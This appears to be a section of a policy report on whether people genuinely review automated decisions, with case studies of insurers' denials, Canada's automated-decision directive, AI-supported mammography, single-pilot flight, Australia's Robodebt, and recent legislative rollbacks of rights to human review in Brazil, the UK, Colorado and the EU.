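Health insurance disputes in the United States show that a qualified person's signature does little to guarantee that the person reviewed the decision. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and doctors signed the denials in batches.

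Reviewing 300,000 denials at an average of 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Those 100 hours could include a few careful reviews, but not many. Even if the doctors had spent all their time on 1% of the claims, they would have had two minutes for each of those and none for the rest.

Cigna responded that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it does not deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. That timing may reduce the harm, but a patient whose claim is denied can still have to pay the bill. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed.

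The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility. The families who sued in 2023 allege that the company stopped paying on the tool's predicted dates, against the advice of patients' doctors. They also allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction and disciplined those who did not. If so, reviewers were formally allowed to disagree with the tool but would have risked their jobs by doing so. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions.

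In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract and bad faith claims continue. The contract claim survived because the company's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judge did not decide whether they had done so.

The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal and more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. On those figures, if 100,000 people received denials, about 200 would appeal and at least 180 would win. That reversal rate is alarming for the 200, but, like the reversal rates in *Mathews*, it is weak evidence about the 99,800 who did not appeal.

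California responded to such reports with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. This is a rights-based mandate, but California already required a clinician to make such denials, and doctors had signed Cigna's denials. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review. Its requirement that an AI tool take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances may do more good than the requirement for a clinician, because a tool that only matches billing codes is unlikely to meet it.

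### Signs of token review

These cases relied on four kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead when used alone.

| Sign | Evidence in the cases | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Very little time per case | Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds | Some cases are simple, and a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it |
| Reviewers almost never depart from the system | A low SCHUFA score nearly always led to refusal; UnitedHealth allegedly set a 1% limit | An accurate system also leads to few overrides, and reviewers can overturn decisions for show |
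| No real authority or competence | Uber did not show what its Kraków staff knew; UnitedHealth allegedly disciplined staff who disagreed | Titles prove little, since Cigna's reviewers were doctors |
| No information beyond the system's output | No evidence that Uber had heard from three of the four drivers | A company can hold an interview after it has decided |

Review time is the easiest sign to check, and a regulator can do so without detailed logs. Suppose a platform employs three reviewers for 160 hours a month each, and they approve 30,000 suspensions in a month. They can have spent an average of at most 58 seconds on each, even if they took no breaks and had no other duties. This would not prove that the review was token, but it would give the regulator reason to ask the platform for an explanation.

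To interpret the number of overrides, the regulator needs an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. If 5% of 10,000 decisions are wrong and careful reviewers catch 40% of the errors, they should correct about 200. A team that corrected three would be very hard to defend. If the error rate were 0.1%, careful reviewers would be expected to correct four, so three would be unremarkable. A fixed minimum override rate would therefore be a bad rule.

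Qualitative evidence matters most when the numbers are ambiguous. A reviewer who takes four minutes per case and agrees with the system 98% of the time could be reviewing carefully or paying little attention. A regulator could ask for ten cases in which she disagreed, and ask what information changed her mind and what her manager did about it. Uber's failure to produce even examples of drivers it had contacted seems to have counted heavily against it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) recommends a similar test for any claim that there is a "human in the loop", which is to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

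### Which failures come to light

The enforcement cases don't show how common token review is. Companies whose reviewers do their jobs properly rarely end up in court over it, so the cases consist almost entirely of failures and alleged failures. They would look much the same whether 5% or 60% of companies used token review.

Many failures also never become cases. People have to know that they can object, and nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to research by the Dutch authority in April 2026, which Rijo cites. Uber's drivers had the support of a union, a human rights organisation and specialist lawyers, and they could compare their experiences. Someone whose online loan application fails usually has none of these advantages and may try another lender instead of objecting.

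Token review is also harder to discover than no review, because the company can truthfully say that a person approved the decision. Wilson and colleagues argue that when systems with human involvement are exempt from legal duties, companies have a reason to say that a human is in the loop without saying what that person does. The cases that reach a judgment may therefore involve the least careful companies, while better disguised token review goes unnoticed.

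The cases described here came from complaints, lawsuits and journalism, so they don't show how common token review is. A regulator could estimate that by inspecting companies at random. If it found token review at 20 of 100 lenders, the rate among all similar lenders would probably be between about 13% and 29%. The cases also arose under rules that required or promised a human decision, so they don't show how the same companies would have behaved under a review floor.

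## Field evidence on review allocated by risk

Radiologists in a Swedish breast screening programme found more cancers with far less reading when the programme assigned them by risk. The Australian government unlawfully demanded A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people after it stopped having officials check welfare debts. Canada and the EU's aviation regulator have also had to decide when people can safely do less of the reviewing. These cases differ in who had to show that less human review would be enough, though none is an exact test of a review floor.

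### One radiologist or two

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, because one may notice a cancer the other misses. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive, with each radiologist reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Programmes are also short of radiologists.

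The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

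With AI, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. False positives did not rise significantly. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 women, so a 44% cut leaves 112, which implies that about 88 of every 100 women had a single reader. In an interim safety check of the first 80,033 women, detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports. The difference was just short of statistical significance, but the result was enough to show that detection had not fallen.

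A higher detection rate can be misleading, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 in the other (about 93). The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group's rate must not be more than 20% higher. The data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The trial does not show that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers, but it did detect a larger share of the cancers present (80.5% against 73.8%). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

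MASAI can't separate the effect of having fewer readers from the effect of the software's help. Two radiologists with the same help might have found more cancers. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, researchers kept both radiologists and added AI as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional double reading, though it would not save much reading.

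The risk score is also much less likely to flag interval cancers than screen-detected ones. In Norwegian data, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45% of interval cancers. For a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader, although a second might well have missed those cancers too. A software update can also change which women get a second reader while the written rule stays the same. A regulator that accepted the trial as justification for fewer readers would therefore need to ask for new evidence after a major update.

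Three features of MASAI probably explain why it went well. Missed cancers usually come to light within a couple of years, so the researchers could count them. They ran the trial before the programme changed its standard practice, with a comparison group and a limit on how much worse the result could be. And a radiologist still read every scan. The trial therefore supports going from two readers to one, but not from one to none, as a lender does when it leaves low-risk refusals unreviewed. The lead author is suitably modest, saying that the results "potentially justify" using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists (quoted in AJMC, 2026).

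### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has used a risk-based rule for human involvement since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, such as eligibility for a benefit. The version that took effect in April 2023 set the following requirements.

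| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Brief and reversible | None required | Nobody in particular |
| II | Short-term and probably reversible | None required | Nobody in particular |
| III | Ongoing and hard to reverse | A person must be able to intervene at set points and must make the final decision | The department's most senior official |
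| IV | Permanent | The same as Level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*). A department therefore cannot avoid the Directive by adding a nominal reviewer.

Each department assigns its own system's level, so it may gain something by scoring the system leniently. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how it manages that risk. Level III starts at 51% of the risk points, or 87 points. The questions about the decision and its impact account for only 60, so a system with the highest possible score on all of them would still be at Level II,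 where no human is required, unless it scored another 27 points in areas like its data or algorithm.

Good risk management can also remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for managing risk gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. If its department has done enough on consultation, audit trails and privacy, the score falls to about 81 points, or 48%. That moves the system to Level II, where the requirement doesn't apply. Some of those measures may be worth more than a tired reviewer, but somebody has to read an audit trail before it can help correct a person's benefit.

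If a department does not know the answer to a question, the instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is the reverse of ALARP, under which an employer's ignorance counts against it.

Employment and Social Development Canada receives about 300,000 requests a year to recalculate unemployment benefits, usually because new information has arrived. It developed a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, and planned to close the "no change" cases without an officer recalculating them, apart from random spot checks. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department gave the system 30 points and put it at Level I. It answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high. The department had to explain separately why the effects on people's rights and the effects on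 their dignity and privacy would be small. It gave the same paragraph both times, about reducing officers' backlog.

The department wrote that the model identifies "no change" claims accurately 90% of the time, and that the worst outcome would be to miss someone entitled to a higher benefit. If that means one closed case in ten is wrong, closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 errors, though some would be overpayments. An officer will do the recalculation if a claimant asks, but Level I does not require the department to tell claimants that a model is used. The rating therefore looks too low, but a higher one might have changed little, because Level II would have required notice but still no human decision.

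Canada's immigration department has rated its systems higher, but never at a level that requires human involvement. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) reports that the department had published seven assessments by September 2023, all at Level II, including one on tools for refugee sponsorship. The department also told Parliament that nobody had found it in breach of the Directive.

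In practice it keeps officers in most of these decisions. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that its system can find a routine visitor visa application eligible, but an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. The system can approve some applications outright for electronic travel authorisations, which many visitors need before flying. Using automation mainly for approvals is a sensible way to allocate review by risk, because a wrong approval rarely harms the applicant. But the department also has tools that only sort applications and assign them to officers, and it considers several of these exempt from assessment, although sorting can matter too. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that an unusually full disclosure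 by the department helped immigration lawyers discover that country of origin and travel history affected how one system categorised people.

Evidence on compliance is thin. Departments had published only five assessments when Treasury Board staff reviewed the Directive for the third time. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies attribute this partly to the pandemic and to the exclusion of systems older than April 2020, but they also think many institutions may not have known about the Directive. The Treasury Board's staff had not disciplined anyone under it. By August 2024, departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Kaye notes that departments do not have to work with the Treasury Board's experts, one of whom acknowledged that the assessments vary in quality.

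In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems. Many of these systems may not affect decisions about anyone, so the smaller number of assessments doesn't show that departments ignored the rule. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and that the register systematically leaves out the discretion and training of the people who operate them. Citizens therefore can't tell from the register whether anyone checks a system's output.

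The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat seems to have recognised part of the problem. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official confirm each system's compliance in writing, and that departments record complaints and cases in which staff overrode the system. Override records would help, but someone outside the department would still need to check the original score.

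### The second pilot

EU rules require at least two pilots on commercial jets, and very long flights carry a third or fourth so the pilots can take turns resting. Airbus and some other manufacturers have wanted to let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. A twelve-hour flight might then need two pilots instead of three. If the third pilot costs €150 an hour (an invented figure), an airline would save €1,800 a flight, or about €1.3 million a year on a route with one daily flight in each direction.

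The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required that flying with one pilot at the controls while the other rests be at least as safe as flying with two at the controls. It commissioned a study from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In 2025 the researchers concluded that they could not demonstrate an equivalent level of safety with current cockpits. A pilot flying alone could fall ill or asleep without anyone noticing, and nobody would be checking that pilot's actions. The resting pilot might be groggy for some time after waking. Even a trip to the toilet would mean leaving the controls unattended or waking a colleague.

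A flight from Frankfurt to Seville in February 2024 shows that the first of these dangers is real. Spanish investigators found that the co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and that the aircraft flew for about ten minutes with nobody in control. The autopilot kept it stable until the captain got back in. Airlines and pilots' unions would probably disagree about whether this is a warning about leaving a pilot alone or evidence that automation can cope for ten minutes.

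The study did not find that flying with one pilot in cruise would cause a particular number of extra accidents. If EASA had needed to prove that the change was dangerous, the same evidence might not have been enough to stop it. The burden of proof mattered especially because fatal accidents are rare. To be 95% confident that the new arrangement caused fewer than one fatal accident in 10 million flight hours, a regulator would need about 30 million hours without one, which it couldn't collect without first allowing the flights. Where nobody can run a trial like MASAI, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose.

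EASA's test was stricter than ALARP because it did not count the airlines' savings. It was closer to MASAI's limit on interval cancers, but did not allow even a slightly worse result. If flying with one pilot in cruise is as safe as flying with two, airlines will keep paying for pilots they don't need until someone can prove it. The burden of proof was probably not the only reason the second pilot stayed. The pilot also had advantages that a loan underwriter lacks, including strong unions and passengers who can easily imagine the consequences of an empty cockpit.

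### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not AI. A computer compared the annual income in tax records with the income recipients had reported each fortnight. Before the scheme, officials picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year and investigated them, asking employers for pay records if necessary. By late 2016, the automated system was starting about 20,000 cases a week. Recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from that.

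Averaging income creates false debts for people whose earnings vary. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits for 13 fortnights. The system spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rule), she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,850 in total. An official who looked at her payslips would have seen that she owed nothing.

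The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income was not a lawful basis for these debts, but the proposal that went to Cabinet indicated that the law did not need to change. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. The Commission also remarked on "how little thought was given to how it would affect welfare recipients".

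The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and had collected about A$751 million of it from some 381,000 people. The government had expected the scheme to save almost A$4.8 billion, but according to figures before the Commission, it saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. That loss excludes the further A$475 million in compensation that the government agreed to pay in 2025.

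A properly applied review floor would almost certainly have kept officials checking the debts. The average debt was about A$4,070. If a manual check cost A$200 and corrected 80% of wrong debts (both invented figures), it would be worth doing whenever more than about 6% of debts were wrong, even without a disproportion factor. The government never made this comparison. It counted what it would collect and save on staff, but not what recipients would lose.

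But any rule that lets an organisation make its own calculation risks leaving out the harm. The department that saves the money also decides what to count, and the people harmed by its errors are often poor and have little influence. When the state is the creditor, money wrongly taken from a recipient is also a gain to the treasury, so a calculation that adds up everyone's gains and losses could treat a false debt as almost harmless, apart from the distress. A floor for debt collection would have to state that money an organisation was never owed does not count as a benefit.

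A right to review was not enough either. Robodebt recipients could ask for an internal review and then appeal to a tribunal, and from 2017 some tribunal members held that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted those decisions rather than appeal to a level where rulings would normally become public, and it kept using averaging for everyone else. Requiring a person to check each debt before the government demanded payment would have protected far more people, if the checks were genuine.

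### Who had to prove their case

| Case | Who had to prove their case | Whether anyone measured errors | Whether harm to the people affected counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Researchers who wanted to replace double reading | Yes, through interval cancers and false positives | Yes, it was the main outcome |
| Canada's Directive | The department, but it scores itself | Departments must monitor outcomes, but there is little public evidence on errors | Yes, as estimated by the department |
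| One pilot in cruise | Those who wanted fewer pilots at the controls | No, accidents are too rare, so researchers analysed hazards | Yes, and airlines' savings did not |
| Robodebt | Recipients | Tribunals found errors, but the department carried on | Barely |

Four cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, especially as the cases differ in many other ways. Measuring errors does not seem essential, because EASA kept the second pilot without being able to count accidents. Nor is it enough, since the tribunals told the Australian government about its errors for more than two years. Who bore the burden of proof fits the outcomes better. In both cases that went well, it lay with those who wanted fewer people, and in the one that clearly failed, it lay with the people harmed. Canada's rule formally puts the burden on the department, but this means little because the department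 also decides whether it has met it.

Measurement gives an organisation a way to justify less review. MASAI's researchers could justify fewer readings because missed cancers eventually appeared. A lender's wrong refusals don't come to light, so under a rule that put the burden of proof on the lender, it would have to keep its reviewers, much as an airline would. It could change that by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and seeing who repaid, though it would have no reason to do so if it could stop reviewing without proof. If it made 200 such loans and lost an average of £150 on each, the test would cost £30,000. In the earlier example, reviewing the middle group of refusals cost £12,000 a year, so a test that justified stopping would pay for itself in two and a half years.

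## Which rules lawmakers have weakened

Both ways of requiring human review are older than the systems they now cover. In 1978, France barred its courts from judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing, and a 1995 EU directive turned the idea into a general right, as Rijo recounts. The British test of reasonable practicability dates from 1949. Governments worried about growth have recently reopened rules of both kinds. They have mostly cut back rights to human review by openly amending or postponing them, though people can often still ask for a reviewer. A government or regulator can weaken proportionality rules with less legislation, by changing which risks count as worth reducing.

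### Brazil takes the person out of the review

Brazil's data protection law of August 2018 let people request a review "by a natural person" of decisions made solely by automated processing, including decisions about credit. In December 2018, President Michel Temer deleted the reference to a natural person by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. In 2019, Congress tried to restore the human reviewer in a milder form by adding a paragraph that left the details to the data protection authority, which was to consider each organisation's nature and size or the volume of data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph that July, and Congress did not override the veto.

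The veto message argued that human review would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable. It also predicted harm to credit-risk analysis and to the supply and price of consumer credit, with effects on inflation and monetary policy. It gave no figures for these costs.

The veto message's warnings about cost look exaggerated. The right would have applied only to people who asked for a review. If one refused applicant in ten had asked for a review costing £4, lenders would have paid an average of 40 pence per refusal, which is hardly enough to affect inflation. The message also objected to human review of "any and every" automated decision, although the vetoed paragraph would have let the authority adjust the duty for small firms. Making some allowance for cost therefore did not protect this rights-based mandate from a veto based on cost.

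Brazilians can still request a review, but the law no longer requires a person to carry it out. A lender could run a loan application through a second model, which may well repeat the first one's mistake. Lawmakers removed the right to human review before the law's main provisions took effect in September 2020, so nobody had used it.

### Britain lets organisations automate more

In 2021 a British government taskforce on regulatory reform recommended abolishing Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The government consulted the public on the idea, most respondents opposed it, and ministers decided to rewrite the article instead. Their bill ran out of time before the 2024 election. The next government, from the other main party, included much the same change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It expected the Act as a whole to add about £10 billion to the economy over ten years. The Act received royal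 assent on 19 June 2025, and according to Rijo, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026.

The old article allowed solely automated decisions only under its three exceptions, whereas the new ones generally allow them, subject to safeguards. An organisation must tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use special category data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

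Little changes for a lender that already relied on the contract exception, since it could automate refusals before and must still provide a person to review them on request. The change matters more to an organisation that had no exception to rely on. An employer that receives 300 applications for a job would have struggled to show that automatic rejection was necessary, because its staff could read them in a few days. It can now reject people automatically and have a person review only the rejections that applicants contest.

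The new text is stricter in one respect. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and when judging this, organisations must consider how far they reached the decision through profiling. "Meaningful" previously came from guidance, so Parliament has given regulators a firmer basis for treating decisions with only token review as solely automated.

Ministers can also make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful and which effects count as significant. Both houses of Parliament must approve these regulations but cannot amend them. This power could matter more than the wording of the Act. If a future regulation counted review by any trained employee with access to the file as meaningful, a five-second glance would exempt a decision from the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

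### Postponement in Colorado and the EU

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have let people appeal adverse decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment, with human review "if technically feasible". The phrase did not mention cost, but a company could have tried to argue that review was not feasible because it lacked the staff. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations about its effect on innovation and asked lawmakers to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they could not agree on changes, so they moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. They have since revised the Act, so the 2024 wording may no longer describe what a Colorado lender owes a refused applicant.

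The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight, in much less time than it has spent on Article 22. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives the dates. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament voted on 16 June, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties would have begun.

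Lawmakers had a practical reason to wait, because the technical standard for human oversight was still a draft that spring and companies could reasonably complain about complying with duties that nobody had spelled out. But lawmakers could have started the simpler duties on time, such as giving overseers the authority to intervene, and postponed only those that depended on standards.

The delay also has a lasting effect because the oversight rules exempt systems already in use when the rules start to apply. For credit scoring and recruitment, that date is now 16 months later. If companies install ten such systems a month (an invented figure), the delay adds 160 systems that may never have to meet the rules.

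The AI Act partly resembles a review floor, but that did not prevent the delay. Companies still had to pay for compliance, and a flexible standard can even strengthen the argument for delay, because nobody knows how much oversight is enough until someone writes the details.

### The EU's attempt to rewrite Article 22

On the same day, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the wider package, which the Commission said would save €5 billion by 2029, as an effort to cut businesses' compliance costs. The bill's preamble refers to the EU's "competitiveness challenge", but also describes the GDPR amendments as clarifications that preserve the level of data protection.

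That description is hard to accept for Article 22. The Commission wanted to replace the current right with a provision that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" on the same three grounds of contract, law and consent. It also wanted the contract exception to apply even if a person could have made the decision.

The first change is small, because "may, but only where" and "may not, unless" cover the same cases, although people might find it harder to enforce a set of conditions than a right of their own. The change to the contract exception matters more. Regulators have read this exception narrowly, and the obvious reason to deny it is that a person could make the decision. Under the Commission's text, a lender with plenty of underwriters could automate every refusal and still call this necessary.

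A looser contract test would let more lenders review only the refusals that applicants contest. In the earlier example, this costs €180 a month, compared with €6,000 for reviewing all 1,000 refusals. Suppose 50 of the refusals are wrong and reviewers catch 40% of the errors they see. They would correct 20 errors by reviewing every refusal, but only two by reviewing on request if one in ten wrongly refused applicants asks for a review.

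Governments in the Council first rejected the proposed change to Article 22 and then brought part of it back. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, was the first full draft from Cyprus, which then chaired the negotiations. It would have left Article 22 as it was by deleting the proposed amendment and the accompanying recital 38, according to *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. EDRi recommended that governments "reject any reopening". In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi took the deletion as a sign that policymakers were listening to civil society, academics and data protection authorities.

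Within two months, Cyprus reinstated an amendment to Article 22 because several governments had asked for one, according to an explanatory note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The new version kept the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and left the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged, but it put the looser contract test in recital 38. Under that recital, a lender relying on the contract exception would not have to show that only a machine could make the decision.

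The Council of the EU's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), appears to follow the same plan. Its operative text restores the words "shall have the right not to be subject to", and its recital provides that the fact that a human could make a decision does not stop an organisation from automating it. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the recital restated the individual's right, with exceptions. If several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. This test compares automated methods only with each other, so it gives a lender no reason to keep its human underwriters. People could still obtain human intervention after an automated decision based on contract or consent.

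Moving the test to a recital weakens the change, because a recital cannot override an article, but the change could still do harm. In a 2023 case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice read similar language elsewhere in the GDPR strictly, asking whether there was a workable and less intrusive alternative. It might read "necessary" just as strictly here. However, the word is vague enough for a recital to influence its meaning, and regulators would find it awkward to insist on human decisions when the legislature had just written that a decision could be automated even if a human could make it. Campaigners could also find a change to a recital harder to explain to the public than the loss of a right.

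### The October position

Ireland took over the negotiations in July. Ambassadors considered a compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it, then agreed a revised version on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). In *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU described the agreed version as a simplification of data protection, privacy and cybersecurity reporting rules. If it kept the May wording on Article 22, the right remains in the article and the looser contract test in the recital.

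The wording of Article 22 could have changed between spring and autumn, in either direction, because other provisions changed a good deal in that time. In April, for example, Cyprus dropped a proposed article that would have expressly allowed organisations to process personal data for AI on the basis of their legitimate interests. It argued that the article added nothing and fitted poorly in a law meant to apply to all technologies. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a similar article was back by October.

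A less conspicuous change could also make human reviews harder to obtain. Cornelißen reports that the October position would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for access to personal data. According to Rijo, most people discover through the right of access that a company made an automated decision about them, and someone who doesn't know this is unlikely to ask for a human reviewer. The May draft aimed this provision at abusive requests, such as those made only to provoke a refusal and claim compensation, and it kept the burden of proof on the company. Most people whose applications were rejected should therefore still be able to get their data, but a company could use the new ground to delay them.

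Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position, though not necessarily to defend privacy. According to Cornelißen, Germany mainly objected that the text protected trade secrets too weakly. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, adds that Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes beforehand. The Council also wants a report on whether data protection duties are proportionate for small companies, which could be used to argue for further cuts.

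None of this is law. Rudl expects Parliament to agree on its position in February 2027, and it must then negotiate a final text with the Council. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. According to Rijo, the privacy campaign group noyb classed 248 amendments from the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group, as weakening privacy.

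Both sides lobbied on the drafts, even though the Council restricted their circulation. noyb's *KI* attacked a leaked Irish draft. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv complained that the Council was backing away from simplifying the GDPR. Organised groups could object before the law changed, but they depended partly on leaks. An ordinary loan applicant would have had little chance of following the debate.

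### Nuclear safety and the value of small risks

Britain kept its proportionality test through at least one earlier campaign to cut regulation. In 2011 the government asked the risk researcher Ragnar Löfstedt to review health and safety law, and he found no case for radically altering it. The government removed many detailed regulations but kept the general duty to do what is reasonably practicable.

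A more direct challenge came from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government set up to find ways to build nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. The taskforce, led by John Fingleton, a former head of Britain's competition authority, reported in November 2025. It said Britain was the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power, partly because of excessive caution. It argued that regulators and developers were applying ALARP in ways that led to heavy spending on very small risks, and it wanted a clearer and more proportionate way to decide when a risk was low enough. The government accepted its recommendations in principle within days.

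This criticism may be right. Money spent on a negligible radiation risk can't be spent on a larger one, and expensive nuclear power may prolong the use of fuels that harm more people. But a small change in the test can remove a precaution even if the statute stays the same.

Suppose a safety system costing £100,000 would prevent 0.01 deaths over its life, a benefit of £22,640 at HSE's current value for preventing a death. With a disproportion factor of 10, the weighted benefit is £226,400 and the operator must install the system. With a factor of 2, it is £45,280 and the system is optional. These figures are illustrative and are not the taskforce's proposals.

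A threshold below which risks no longer matter would have a similar effect. In the earlier lending example, treating any error rate below 1.5% as acceptable would cut reviews from 4,000 to 1,000, and reviewers would correct 40 wrong refusals instead of 52.

The United States has gone further with a related rule for radiation. Under "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), an operator must keep doses as far below the legal limit as is reasonable, considering cost and the available technology. The rule rests largely on the assumption that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon that assumption. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both the assumption and ALARA, as part of a plan to license reactors more quickly.

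How much protection is worth buying depends on whether very low doses are assumed to be harmful. If 1,000 workers each avoid one millisievert of radiation, their combined dose falls by one sievert. At a commonly used risk of about 5% per sievert, that prevents 0.05 deaths, worth $500,000 if each death is valued at $10 million. If doses this low are harmless, avoiding them is worth nothing. The evidence at very low doses is uncertain, so scientists can reasonably disagree, but the choice of assumption affects the result far more than any ordinary adjustment to costs.

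The Department of Energy, which regulates its own laboratories and some experimental reactors, moved faster than the commission. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright decided to remove ALARA from the department's rules. That month the broadcaster NPR reported that the department had rewritten its internal safety orders for new reactors and shared them with the companies concerned, but had not published them. Fixed dose limits remain, but operators lose the duty to reduce doses below those limits when doing so is cheap.

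### What lawmakers cut, and who could object

| Rule | Main route | What changed | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's right to human review | Decree, then veto | Review no longer has to involve a person | Congress could have overridden the veto |
| UK GDPR, Article 22 | Amendment, with ministerial power over definitions | Automation needs fewer justifications; human intervention on request remains | Consultation respondents and Parliament; Parliament can reject later definitions but not amend them |
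| Colorado's AI Act | Delay, then revision | People waited longer for an appeal | State legislators and lobby groups |
| GDPR, Article 22 (May 2026 draft) | Recital | Organisations could use the contract exception more easily | Governments, Parliament and groups that obtain the drafts |
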